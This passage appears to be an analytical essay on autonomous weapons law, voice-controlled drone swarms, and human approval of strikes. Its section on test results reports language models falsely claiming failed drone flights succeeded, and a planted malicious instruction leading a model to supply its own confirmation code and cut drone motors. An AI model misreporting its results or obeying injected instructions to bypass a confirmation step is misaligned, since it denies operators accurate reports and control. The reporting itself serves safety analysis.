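The phrase "becomes apparent" seems to leave a loophole, because nothing becomes apparent to an operator who has stopped watching. The ICRC would close it by requiring attackers to keep gathering information during the attack where they can. An operator who turned off a working video feed to avoid learning of a reason to stop the attack would have a poor defence.

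A commander who can choose between weapons also has some duty to prefer one that can be recalled. The ICRC argues that commanders who use an autonomous weapon are not excused from taking a precaution that another available weapon would have made feasible. If a piloted drone could destroy the same vehicle and let its pilot turn away at the last moment, the law may require the army to use it. Sari cites William Boothby, an authority on weapons law, for a similar view about crewed aircraft. But commanders do not always have to choose the weapon that is easiest to recall, because they can also consider the risk to their own forces and other needs for scarce reconnaissance aircraft.

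A duty to build a link that doesn't yet exist is harder to find. Article 57 applies to people who plan a particular attack in the circumstances of the time, and an officer in the valley at dawn cannot fit radios to twenty drones. But if the law considered only what was possible that morning, an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons without radios. Comparing the drones with other available weapons prevents this only while the army still owns another weapon that could do the job.

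Some lawyers have argued for duties that start earlier. Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, reads the protocol as placing a general obligation on states to develop the means of gathering information about targets, in line with their resources. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor found that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets. Both duties concern learning about targets rather than recalling weapons, and the committee's wording refers to equipment that already exists. Requiring a new radio link would therefore extend either duty.

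The ICRC holds that autonomous weapons must be designed so that users can monitor them and intervene in time. But it wants a new treaty to require this, which suggests that existing law does not do so clearly enough. States that have joined Protocol I must review each new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A munition without a communications link could pass that review for use over open sea and still be unlawful to use over farmland.

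On the most defensible reading, the law does not generally require an army to build a recall link, but an army without one can lawfully use the weapon in fewer places and for shorter periods. Without a link, the judgment made at launch has to remain valid for the whole search. The officer might justify a long search of the valley if there were a link and regular reconnaissance, because someone could act on each new report.

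An army could also design a weapon to continue when its recall link fails and stop only when it receives a valid recall order. Jamming the link would then not disable the weapon, as Schmitt and Thurnher feared it could with drones that depend on a link to an operator. This design would preserve most of the military benefit of autonomy, although the enemy could still block the recall or try to fake one.

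### Loitering munitions and mines

Weapons that can search for hours make the legal problem of delay a practical one. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles after launch, according to a Brookings Institution analysis that Sari cites. An army can launch it without knowing where any radar is. By contrast, a person directs the American HARM missile at a radar, which the missile must then find during a short flight. At the invented rate of 0.2 civilian vehicles an hour, the chance that at least one arrives during a two-and-a-half-hour search is about 39%. For a missile that reaches its target within two minutes, the chance is less than 1%.

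Delay can also change what an instruction covers. Israel's SPICE-250 guided munition recognises targets from images. In its standard use, according to Sari, a pilot selects a type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon. The manufacturer leaves customers to set the rules on whether a weapon that cannot find its assigned target may attack something else, and has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. With that upgrade, a weapon released to hit one vehicle could select another. If the pilot had not identified the second vehicle before release, the verification of the first would not cover it.

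Mines are the extreme case of delay, since one can explode years after someone lays it. Sari thinks that people who liken the Harpy to a mine overlook crucial differences. A mine reacts passively to pressure or proximity, while the Harpy actively searches and compares what it finds with a library of targets. That is a good reason to expect the Harpy to make fewer mistakes. But with both weapons, a person makes the last decision without knowing when the weapon will strike or exactly what it will hit.

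Some practical differences favour mines. An army can fence a minefield and put up warning signs, which it can hardly do for an area that drones are secretly searching. But the munition runs out of fuel within hours, while mines can kill people long after a war.

States made specific rules for mines in addition to the general rules on attacks. They first restricted anti-personnel mines, and most states later banned them, though anti-vehicle mines remain lawful. The ICRC traces the restrictions through a 1980 protocol and a stricter one from 1996. Under the 1996 protocol, when an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

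A long gap between the human act and the explosion does not by itself make a strike unlawful. If it did, laying anti-vehicle mines would be unlawful too. But the history of mine law also suggests that general rules are not precise enough to deal with delay. The treaty duty to protect civilians from mines may only spell out what the law already required, but no one could have derived the 30-day limit from Article 57.

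### What the law settles

Protocol I does not require a person to approve a strike at the moment it happens, so an earlier instruction can lawfully lead to a later strike. But a strike is not lawful merely because the target fits the instruction. The attackers need current information when they launch, and if they learn that the attack would be unlawful, they must stop it if they still can.

States differ on how certain attackers must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, British guidance gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where there is "substantial doubt". Norway requires it to be more likely than not that the target is lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation". The standard affects how old an attacker's information can be, since a twenty-minute-old report might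 satisfy one standard and fail another.

Sari prefers a variable standard, under which the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. That seems sensible when a strike is delayed. A commander could reasonably act on an older report of a rocket launcher about to fire at a town, but not on an equally old report of a parked supply truck. The drawback is that a commander who badly wants to attack will probably overestimate the advantage.

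The UN expert group's drafts did not resolve whether an earlier instruction covers a later strike. The draft report that the ICRC reviewed in August 2026 would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects attackers cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This would tie the permissible delay to how far ahead a commander can foresee the consequences, without setting a limit in minutes or hours.

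An earlier draft, from June, called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean a person must either answer for the assessment or perform it. If answering for it is enough, an officer could give a general order at dawn and rely on a well-tested weapon to verify each target later. If a person must perform the whole assessment, an officer who will lose contact with the weapon must complete it before launch, and the order can cover only strikes whose lawfulness the officer can judge at that point.

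## Whether a spoken order carries enough human judgment

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered companies up to $100 million to build software that would let one person direct a fleet of drones by voice. If the law allows an officer to give a general order and let a weapon find the targets, many officers may give that order out loud. A spoken order passes through several programs before any drone moves, and each program can change the order's meaning.

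### The Orchestrator contest

Three military bodies launched the contest: the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon; the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over an earlier effort to buy drones by the thousand; and the Navy. DIU (2026) asked for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that would work with many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the warfare group's director, wanted people to give drones orders much as they give them to troops, "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", rather than by "clicking through menus". He also said the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

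Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes two sample orders from the contest's guidance. One puts five craft into a diagonal formation, which leaves very little to the software. The other tells them to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This leaves the software to work out what counts as a threat, and doesn't specify what the drones should do if one crosses the line.

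The guidance also accounted for intermittent radio links by requiring the software to show operators realistically what it could still communicate with, "preventing false assumptions of control".

The Pentagon planned a contest of five phases over six months, the Bloomberg reporter Manson writes in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. Companies had to be ready for testing within ten days of selection, and any that failed a phase would drop out. The first phase involved only software, and later ones would use live vehicles. The Pentagon's description of the later phases mentions "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination", which probably means a whole mission, including any strike.

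Most public information about the entrants comes from anonymous sources. Manson reported that the Pentagon had selected a joint bid from SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI. Two other successful bids listed OpenAI as a partner, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* also lists Palantir among the companies that advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google advanced too, but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of resources.

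Anthropic bid unsuccessfully for work on the swarm while it was arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. A person familiar with the bid told reporters that the company did not think the work crossed its red line, because a human could still monitor the swarm and stop it. That role would be human-on-the-loop oversight rather than human-in-the-loop control.

Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Some defence officials told Bloomberg that the same restriction should apply to everyone, with generative AI translating orders but not controlling how the drones behave.

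The contest has run well past six months. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and said it would publish the results when the contest finishes, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, the best evidence on how well such software interprets orders comes from university experiments.

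### From speech to action

Several academic systems do a job similar to the Orchestrator's and follow roughly the same sequence. Suppose an officer guarding a river crossing tells an orchestrator, "Stop any armed vehicle crossing the bridge before dusk."

A speech-recognition program first turns the sound into text. Wind, rotor noise and unfamiliar accents cause mistakes, and the text loses the speaker's tone of voice. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, found that even with clean audio, standard recognition software often confused numbers and colours with words that sound the same, such as "too" for "two" and "read" for "red". If the officer had said "an armed vehicle", the text might have come out as "unarmed vehicle". Their system uses context to correct such mistakes, changing "drone too" to "drone two"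 because a number should follow the word "drone". Since the correction is a guess, the system also lowers its confidence in the order.

Next, a language model works out what the speaker wants, and it may add things the speaker never said. Strachan, in *Team Players*, a trade magazine article about the contest, warns that language models tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions. One check is a short list of permitted actions. Ameri and colleagues allow 13, such as inspecting, landing and reporting battery level, and their system rejects anything else. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes a speech-driven system for robot swarms that also runs each command through a safety classifier before the model plans anything. These checks would help less in the bridge case, because an armed drone's list of permitted actions has to include attacking.

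The model then writes its interpretation as a structured task, which is like a form with fields for the action, the drones involved, and details such as place or time. Anything without a field is lost, including the officer's reason for wanting the vehicles stopped. *CommandSwarm* uses a conventional program to reject badly formed plans. Such a program can catch an impossible time, but not a plausible one that the officer didn't mean. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning spacecraft manoeuvres, has a safeguard that would suit weapons well. Its model must fill in only what the command explicitly supports and leave the rest blank. A blank field can alert the officer to a decision that nobody has made yet.

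The software may then ask for confirmation. Under Ameri and colleagues' rules, it carries out an ordinary command when its confidence is high, asks for confirmation when its confidence is moderate, and asks the speaker to repeat the command when its confidence is low. Critical commands always need confirmation. The value of this step depends on what the officer sees or hears. If the software repeats "stop any armed vehicle", the officer will agree without learning how it interpreted the order. If it displays "destroy any vehicle with a mounted gun on the bridge until 20:40", the officer can object to "destroy".

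Finally, planning software divides the task among the drones, and it can misapply a limit that the officer meant for the whole group. If the officer allows two strikes and the software gives each of four drones a limit of two, the group can make eight. Ameri and colleagues leave this step to conventional algorithms, which always produce the same plan from the same input. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that with a language model, identical inputs can lead to different swarm behaviour, so an order that worked in training might produce something else in combat.

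Plans can also change after the officer has confirmed them. The orchestrator from the American firm Scout AI takes spoken commands, verifies the mission plan and gives each vehicle a role. According to NextGenDefense, it then adjusts the tasks as needed. That is useful when a drone breaks down, but if an adjustment changes the target, the officer's confirmation doesn't cover the new one.

### What the bridge order leaves open

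Even if the software transcribed every word correctly, it would not have a complete instruction.

- **"Stop"** could mean blocking the road, firing a warning shot, disabling the engine or killing everyone in the vehicle.
- **"Armed"** could describe a truck with a machine gun on the back, or a farmer's car with a hunting rifle behind the seat.
- **"Any"** leaves no room for exceptions. The officer presumably doesn't want to hit a friendly patrol or a crew trying to surrender. The law also lets medics carry light weapons for self-defence, so an ambulance could be "armed".
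- **"Crossing"** might cover a vehicle that is still approaching the bridge, or one that has started to turn back.
- **"Before dusk"** might be when the permission ends or just when the officer expects the vehicles. Dusk itself could mean sunset or the end of twilight, which is often half an hour or more later.

The order also sets no limit on the number of strikes. An officer who expected one raiding party might want to reconsider after five vehicles had been hit, particularly if most of them turned out to be carrying fleeing police.

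Better speech recognition would not fix these gaps. Some are things the officer knows but did not mention, and a good language model might guess those correctly. Others are decisions the officer has not made. If the officer has never thought about hunting rifles, for example, there is no intention about them for the software to recover.

Limiting a language model to translating orders may not make it safe, because a translation can settle whom to attack and with how much force. If the officer says "stop" and the model writes "destroy" in the action box, it has chosen lethal force over a warning shot. If it writes "any vehicle containing a weapon" in the target box, it has decided that a farmer with a weapon in his vehicle is a target. The model doesn't fly a drone or release a weapon in either case, and a company could truthfully describe its work as translation. For the restriction to mean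 much, the model would have to leave such boxes blank for the officer to fill in.

### How often the software gets orders right

Researchers have tested parts of this process, but none of the experiments here included military conditions such as gunfire, frightened speakers or orders to attack.

Ameri and colleagues tested spoken commands for a group of inspection drones. A program wrote the commands, and a speech synthesiser read them aloud in 11 regional accents. The researchers ran each recording twice, once clean and once with background noise. To imitate an overloaded operator, they left out the name of the drone or team 15% of the time. They also corrupted about one command in twenty so that a harmless word, such as "report", resembled a critical one, such as "abort".

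| What the system got right | Clean audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 91.5% | 84.6% |
| The drone or team addressed | 75.4% | 70.4% |
| Both | 70.5% | 62.9% |
| Both, without correcting for similar-sounding words | 50.6% | 42.5% |

With the correction, the system still misread about three commands in ten under good conditions. The design sends doubtful commands back to the speaker, so the drones would not necessarily have acted on every misreading. But the language model sets its own confidence score, so a confident mistake about a non-critical command could get through. The researchers used a small model that runs on a local computer. A larger one might do better, but the Pentagon wants software that can eventually work without a cloud connection, which favours small models.

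Errors add up because every part of an order has to be right. Suppose the bridge order has four boxes, for the action, the type of target, the place and the time when permission ends. If the software fills each one correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole order is correct is

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

At 97% accuracy per box, about one order in nine would contain at least one mistake. To get 99% of orders completely right, the software would have to fill each box correctly about 99.75% of the time. The 97% is invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they seldom fully are, since a burst of noise can spoil two words at once. But the same method comes close to Ameri and colleagues' results. With clean audio, their system got one part right 91.5% of the time and the other 75.4%. Multiplying those gives 69%, and the system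 got both parts right 70.5% of the time.

Typed commands avoid the problem of noise. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected 11 language-model configurations to two widely used drone autopilots and scored 1,010 simulated flights using flight records. Eight of the 11 configurations passed at least 90% of six routine missions with one autopilot, and seven did with the other. These rates are much higher than the 40% of missions completed by the best combination of models in *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

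The results look worse when timing is counted. One mission required the drone to hover for about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that, and in 53 the drone stopped hovering before eight seconds. When Ramos Silva and Burke counted hover time as part of the mission, the number of configurations passing 90% fell from eight to one with the first autopilot and from seven to three with the second. They conclude that a language model has no clock, and that ordinary code should handle any deadline. For the bridge, the officer would have to approve an exact time, and a simple timer on each drone would have to end its permission to attack.

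The models also reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. In 28 of those cases, the false report stemmed from a message from the researchers' own server, such as "success" when the server had accepted a movement command but the drone had not yet moved. In the other 34, no such message prompted the claim. An officer who hears "bridge secured" from an orchestrator like this would need another way to verify it.

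Ramos Silva and Burke's test of confirmation produced the most worrying result for weapons. Before carrying out a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors in flight, their server sent the language model the question "are you sure?" and required a one-time code. No person saw the question. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the model's input, a model that followed it returned the code and cut the motors. This happened with both a large model and a small one. An orchestrator with a confirmation step could therefore still launch an attack that no person confirmed.

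Simpler software did better than the language models. The server blocked every command that would have taken a drone outside its permitted zone. A script with no language model completed a 38-minute flight despite a four-minute disconnection, whereas only three of nine long missions succeeded when a model supervised them. These results support the view of the officials who want to limit language models to interpreting the order. Once the officer has approved a structured task, conventional software can carry out much of it more predictably than a language model can.

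### The comparison with a human subordinate

The best argument for speech is that armies have always relied on spoken orders, including orders to kill. When a captain tells a sergeant to hold a bridge, nobody accuses the captain of failing to exercise judgment, so it seems odd to call a spoken order inadequate for a drone. Breaking Defense also points out that people talk faster than they type, and that soldiers in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. *Meaningful Human Command* adds that mission orders, which set a goal and constraints but leave the method open, suit autonomous systems well.

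But much of the judgment in that exchange comes from the sergeant. When she hears the bridge order, she may know that a friendly patrol is due back at six, and she can ask what to do about ambulances. If a farmer drives up at five with a rifle behind the seat, she can tell that the captain didn't mean him. A swarm has no sergeant, so either software has to interpret the order or the captain has to settle these points in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* accepts part of this, saying that the commander's intent and constraints would need to be in a form a machine can act on.

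Software could also ask questions, but it often doesn't. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave language models ambiguous questions. The models could often recognise the ambiguity when asked about it, but in ordinary use they overwhelmingly answered without seeking clarification. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. Orders to drones are different from questions to a chatbot, but an orchestrator that acted on ambiguous orders without asking for clarification would be dangerous.

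Training helps agents ask for clarification. In one test, an agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) did so for 85.6% of vague instructions but went ahead without asking on the rest, about one in seven.

People are not as good at questioning unclear instructions as the argument about sergeants assumes. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared humans and language models on a building task and found that people seldom questioned ambiguous wording directly. In one example, a human builder acted on an unclear instruction and only later discovered how much work it involved. In another, a model offered the two possible meanings and asked which was right. Sergeants know their job better than volunteers know a building game, and they have more reason to ask. Still, the fair comparison for a machine is with real soldiers who are tired, rushed and sometimes reluctant to question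 an officer.

The more important difference is when a question can arise. An orchestrator can ask what "armed" means before launch, but the farmer turns up later, when jamming may have cut the link. The contest's designers expect this, and Breaking Defense describes the challenge as building software that adapts its plan to new information without "freezing up and asking the human for new instructions". A sergeant at the bridge can also lose radio contact, but she can still use her own judgment. Some robotics research tries to give machines a similar ability. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that works out what would count as success when its instructions leave this unclear. That helps when a robot has to find something in an unfamiliar building, but in a weapon it would mean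 that the machine decides what the order was for.

Soldiers must also refuse plainly unlawful orders. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a manifestly unlawful order does not excuse a soldier who commits a war crime. Many soldiers obey such orders anyway. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of villagers. But some refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got them out. If an officer gives the order to a swarm, there may be nobody at the scene who can refuse.

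Software can refuse some orders more dependably than people do. In 110 trials by Ramos Silva and Burke that involved flying a drone out of its permitted zone, the language models declined 48 times and the server blocked the other 62. Designers could similarly stop a drone from attacking a hospital whose position they know. But this only works for rules that engineers can write beforehand, and the officer's own side writes them, whereas a soldier can recognise an atrocity that nobody thought to prohibit.

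The tradition of spoken orders therefore supports some uses of an orchestrator much better than others. One test is whether an order would be reasonable to give a recipient who does exactly what it says, never asks a question after launch and never refuses. "Hit the second truck, the one by the gate" passes if the speaker is looking at the truck and the software has identified the right one. The bridge order fails, and although the officer could repair it by naming the vehicle types, the permitted force, the exceptions, the number of strikes and the exact time permission ends, that is close to filling in the menus that Donovan wants to avoid.

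### Voice and button

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, Additional Protocol I, British policy and the UN expert group's December 2025 draft set no separate standard for spoken orders. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system, whether they use a microphone or a button. The directive calls for human judgment, as Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* points out, and a person can exercise judgment through any device that conveys it accurately.

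In a January 2026 test under the Pentagon's Swarm Forge project, a leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a single operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If the operator had designated the same tanks by voice, and the software had understood correctly, the human would have decided just as much.

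CSIS wants to change the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it runs on a computer at headquarters and only gives orders to drones. This could indirectly affect voice control, because reviewers would have to examine such software as a weapon in its own right. The definition would cover a program that turned "stop any armed vehicle" into a list of targets and sent drones after them, but probably not one that only filled in a form for an officer to approve.

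The rules therefore depend almost entirely on an order's content and timing, but in practice the form of an order affects its content. A menu can require the officer to enter an expiry time before continuing, while an officer giving a spoken order can leave it out without the order sounding incomplete. Menus are slow partly because they require these decisions. An orchestrator could keep the speed of speech for most of the order and still require the missing details before it releases a weapon.

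It may also be unclear who is giving a spoken order. Strachan imagines a watch officer who has to speak an authorisation code before underwater drones will strike. A code would help against a bystander or an imitated voice, though anyone who overheard it could use it unless it changed each time.

The rules for confirmation should also depend on what the order does. Ameri and colleagues require confirmation before aborting a mission, which makes sense for inspection drones because a misheard "abort" wastes the flight. For an armed swarm, a mistaken "stop" might mean losing a target, but a delay in stopping could kill people. Ramos Silva and Burke already let an emergency order to land or return go through without a confirmation code. An armed orchestrator could likewise accept "cease fire" without a code, but require a person to confirm the full written task before any attack.

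## Whether human approval works in combat

Requiring a person to confirm an attack helps only if the request reaches that person in time and they can answer it well. People who want to loosen the requirement argue that live approval is often impossible in a modern war and that, where it is possible, it is often a formality. Most of the evidence on the first claim comes from Ukraine. The evidence on the second comes from experiments on how people treat a machine's advice, from Gaza, and from the American strikes on Iran in 2026.

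### Approval under jamming

Besides the commander's figure of 25 kilometres for the drone-saturated zone in Ukraine, the Lieber Institute article mentions assessments of 15 to 20 kilometres and widening. Drone operators are in danger there too. Since 2024 an elite Russian drone unit, Rubicon, has hunted Ukrainian forces well behind the front, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants the drones to be fully autonomous. Moving operators back protects them and keeps a human making the decision, but each drone then depends on a longer communications link.

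Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that his team is planning for front-line drones that will soon have no connection to a pilot. He also said that the share of drones hitting their targets keeps falling.

If the link drops after lock-on, the operator has still approved the strike, and a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers the last 300 metres in only ten seconds. But someone may walk up to the target vehicle in that time, and the operator can no longer call the strike off.

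Fibre-optic drones let a person watch the target until impact despite radio jamming, because video and commands travel along a thin cable that the drone unreels as it flies. The cable also limits these drones, since it adds weight, can snag, and must be as long as the flight path.

Live approval is therefore impossible mainly when a drone is beyond the reach of a cable and loses contact before anyone has picked a target. Armies want to send drones on such missions, but the software then has to find the target by itself. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who said that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. It also cites Pentagon data from 2024 on Maven, the American military's main AI targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60%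 of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. AI has improved quickly since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. They still help explain why Ukrainian drone firms, as they told the magazine, keep a person for the final strike.

### The ten-drone test

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (August 2026) examined a claim, which surfaced on 10 June, that Ukrainian forces had launched ten small autonomous drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their own communications links, searched for targets with onboard AI, and attacked without any human input into the final decision. If the claim is true, this is the first publicly reported case of fully autonomous weapons killing people in combat.

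The claim rests on one named source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to New Scientist. Nobody watched the attack. According to Tom's Hardware, people later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Those flights could show what had died or burned, but they could easily miss a wounded person who had crawled away, and they may not have established which drone hit what. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter because he builds autonomous systems and thinks Ukraine should relax its rules.

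Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially maintains that it does not field systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement. An earlier article in Small Wars Journal describes the episode as a one-off and says Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. That wording would allow software to finish an attack an operator has begun. The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, which is harder to reconcile with the rule unless the rule covers only attacks on people.

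The test is weak evidence that approval was impossible. The drones cut their own links, and people later flew piloted reconnaissance drones over the same ground, though jamming may have been lighter by then or those drones may have flown higher. According to the public account, the developers were testing whether the drones could kill without a human, and nobody has reported that a human could not have taken part. The drones were also instructed to destroy everything they encountered, which is about as broad as an instruction can be and is tolerable only where everything is a lawful target.

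### Fifty seconds

Approval can also be impossible with a perfect link, because there is no time. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second:

$$\frac{15{,}000\ \text{m}}{300\ \text{m/s}} = 50\ \text{s}$$

If the crew needs to destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship, they have 40 of the 50 seconds to hit it. An interceptor flying at 600 metres a second takes five seconds to get there, which leaves 35 seconds to confirm the radar track, decide and fire. One trained person can do that for one missile. If four missiles arrive together, the same person has less than nine seconds for each. A single missile flying three times as fast would leave about eight seconds.

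Cheap attack drones are much slower, but their number makes them difficult to handle. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second takes five minutes to cover the 15 kilometres. In a raid of 60, one operator has five seconds for each drone, while ten operators sharing the work have 50. One person could also approve intercepting the whole raid at once, since the drones are a discrete group that the person has identified. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for each interception in such a raid could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. That is probably right when the raid is large and nothing else is in the airspace. Wrongly shooting down an uncrewed drone usually wastes only an interceptor, which is a much smaller loss than the ship a defender may lose by hesitating over a missile.

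In attacks on people, a mistaken strike usually does more harm than a delay. If an operator spends five more minutes checking a truck parked under trees, the truck may drive off, but the army may get another chance to hit it. If the operator hurries and the truck belongs to a farmer, the strike can't be undone. Soldiers storming a trench and a rocket launcher about to fire at a town are exceptions, because waiting then gets people killed on the operator's own side. But the 50 seconds available to a ship's crew don't show how long an army has to decide whether to bomb a house.

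### What experiments on automation bias found

Even when there is time for approval, the person may accept whatever the machine recommends, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

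Each volunteer had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds per round. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which the researchers described either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Volunteers could change their answer after receiving it.

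They did so 23% of the time. For AI advice, the rate depended on how much the volunteer knew about AI. The model's estimate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who have just begun to understand a subject.

However, the volunteers were not necessarily wrong to change their answers. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, while tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. It is fairly sensible for someone who is close to guessing to switch after hearing that a thoroughly tested system disagrees.

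*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025 and were more skilled at it, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the survey group.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other factors. Training might explain the gap, but the experiment did not vary training, and people who choose a military academy differ from other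 students in many ways.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discounted good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers seem to have counted it as a rejection when a cadet already had the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it doesn't appear to leave out the rounds in which the cadet was already right. If they did count this way, the experiment doesn't establish that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

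People have died both when operators relied on automated systems and when they rejected correct information from them. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in the automated identification systems and partly to an established habit of leaving the automatic settings on. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

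None of the volunteers in either experiment had anything at stake, which probably matters. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected studies from many fields and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. All four studies without the bias used experts doing work that fitted their field, and three studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. These results are encouraging for officers who know their job and have time to do it, but none of them comes from people who had already approved many targets during a night shift.

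Better software could make the problem worse. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### Lavender

The best-known account of empty approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham published the account in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. At one point, as many as 37,000 people were on the list of potential targets. The officers said the army knew the system was right about 90% of the time.

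An officer quoted in Longreads (2024) said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described personally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was male. The Conversation mentions another report, in which an Israeli intelligence source said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

In a statement published in full as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the Israeli army denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under army directives, analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for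 each one.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The army stated what its directives require of reviews, while the officers described what they did, and soldiers do not always follow directives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But one side must be wrong, or using words very loosely, about whether Lavender identified militants.

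Outsiders can't settle the matter. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. In a footnote citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and say they think Lavender's use reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person who described their own habits early in the war, so it is not an average for the army.

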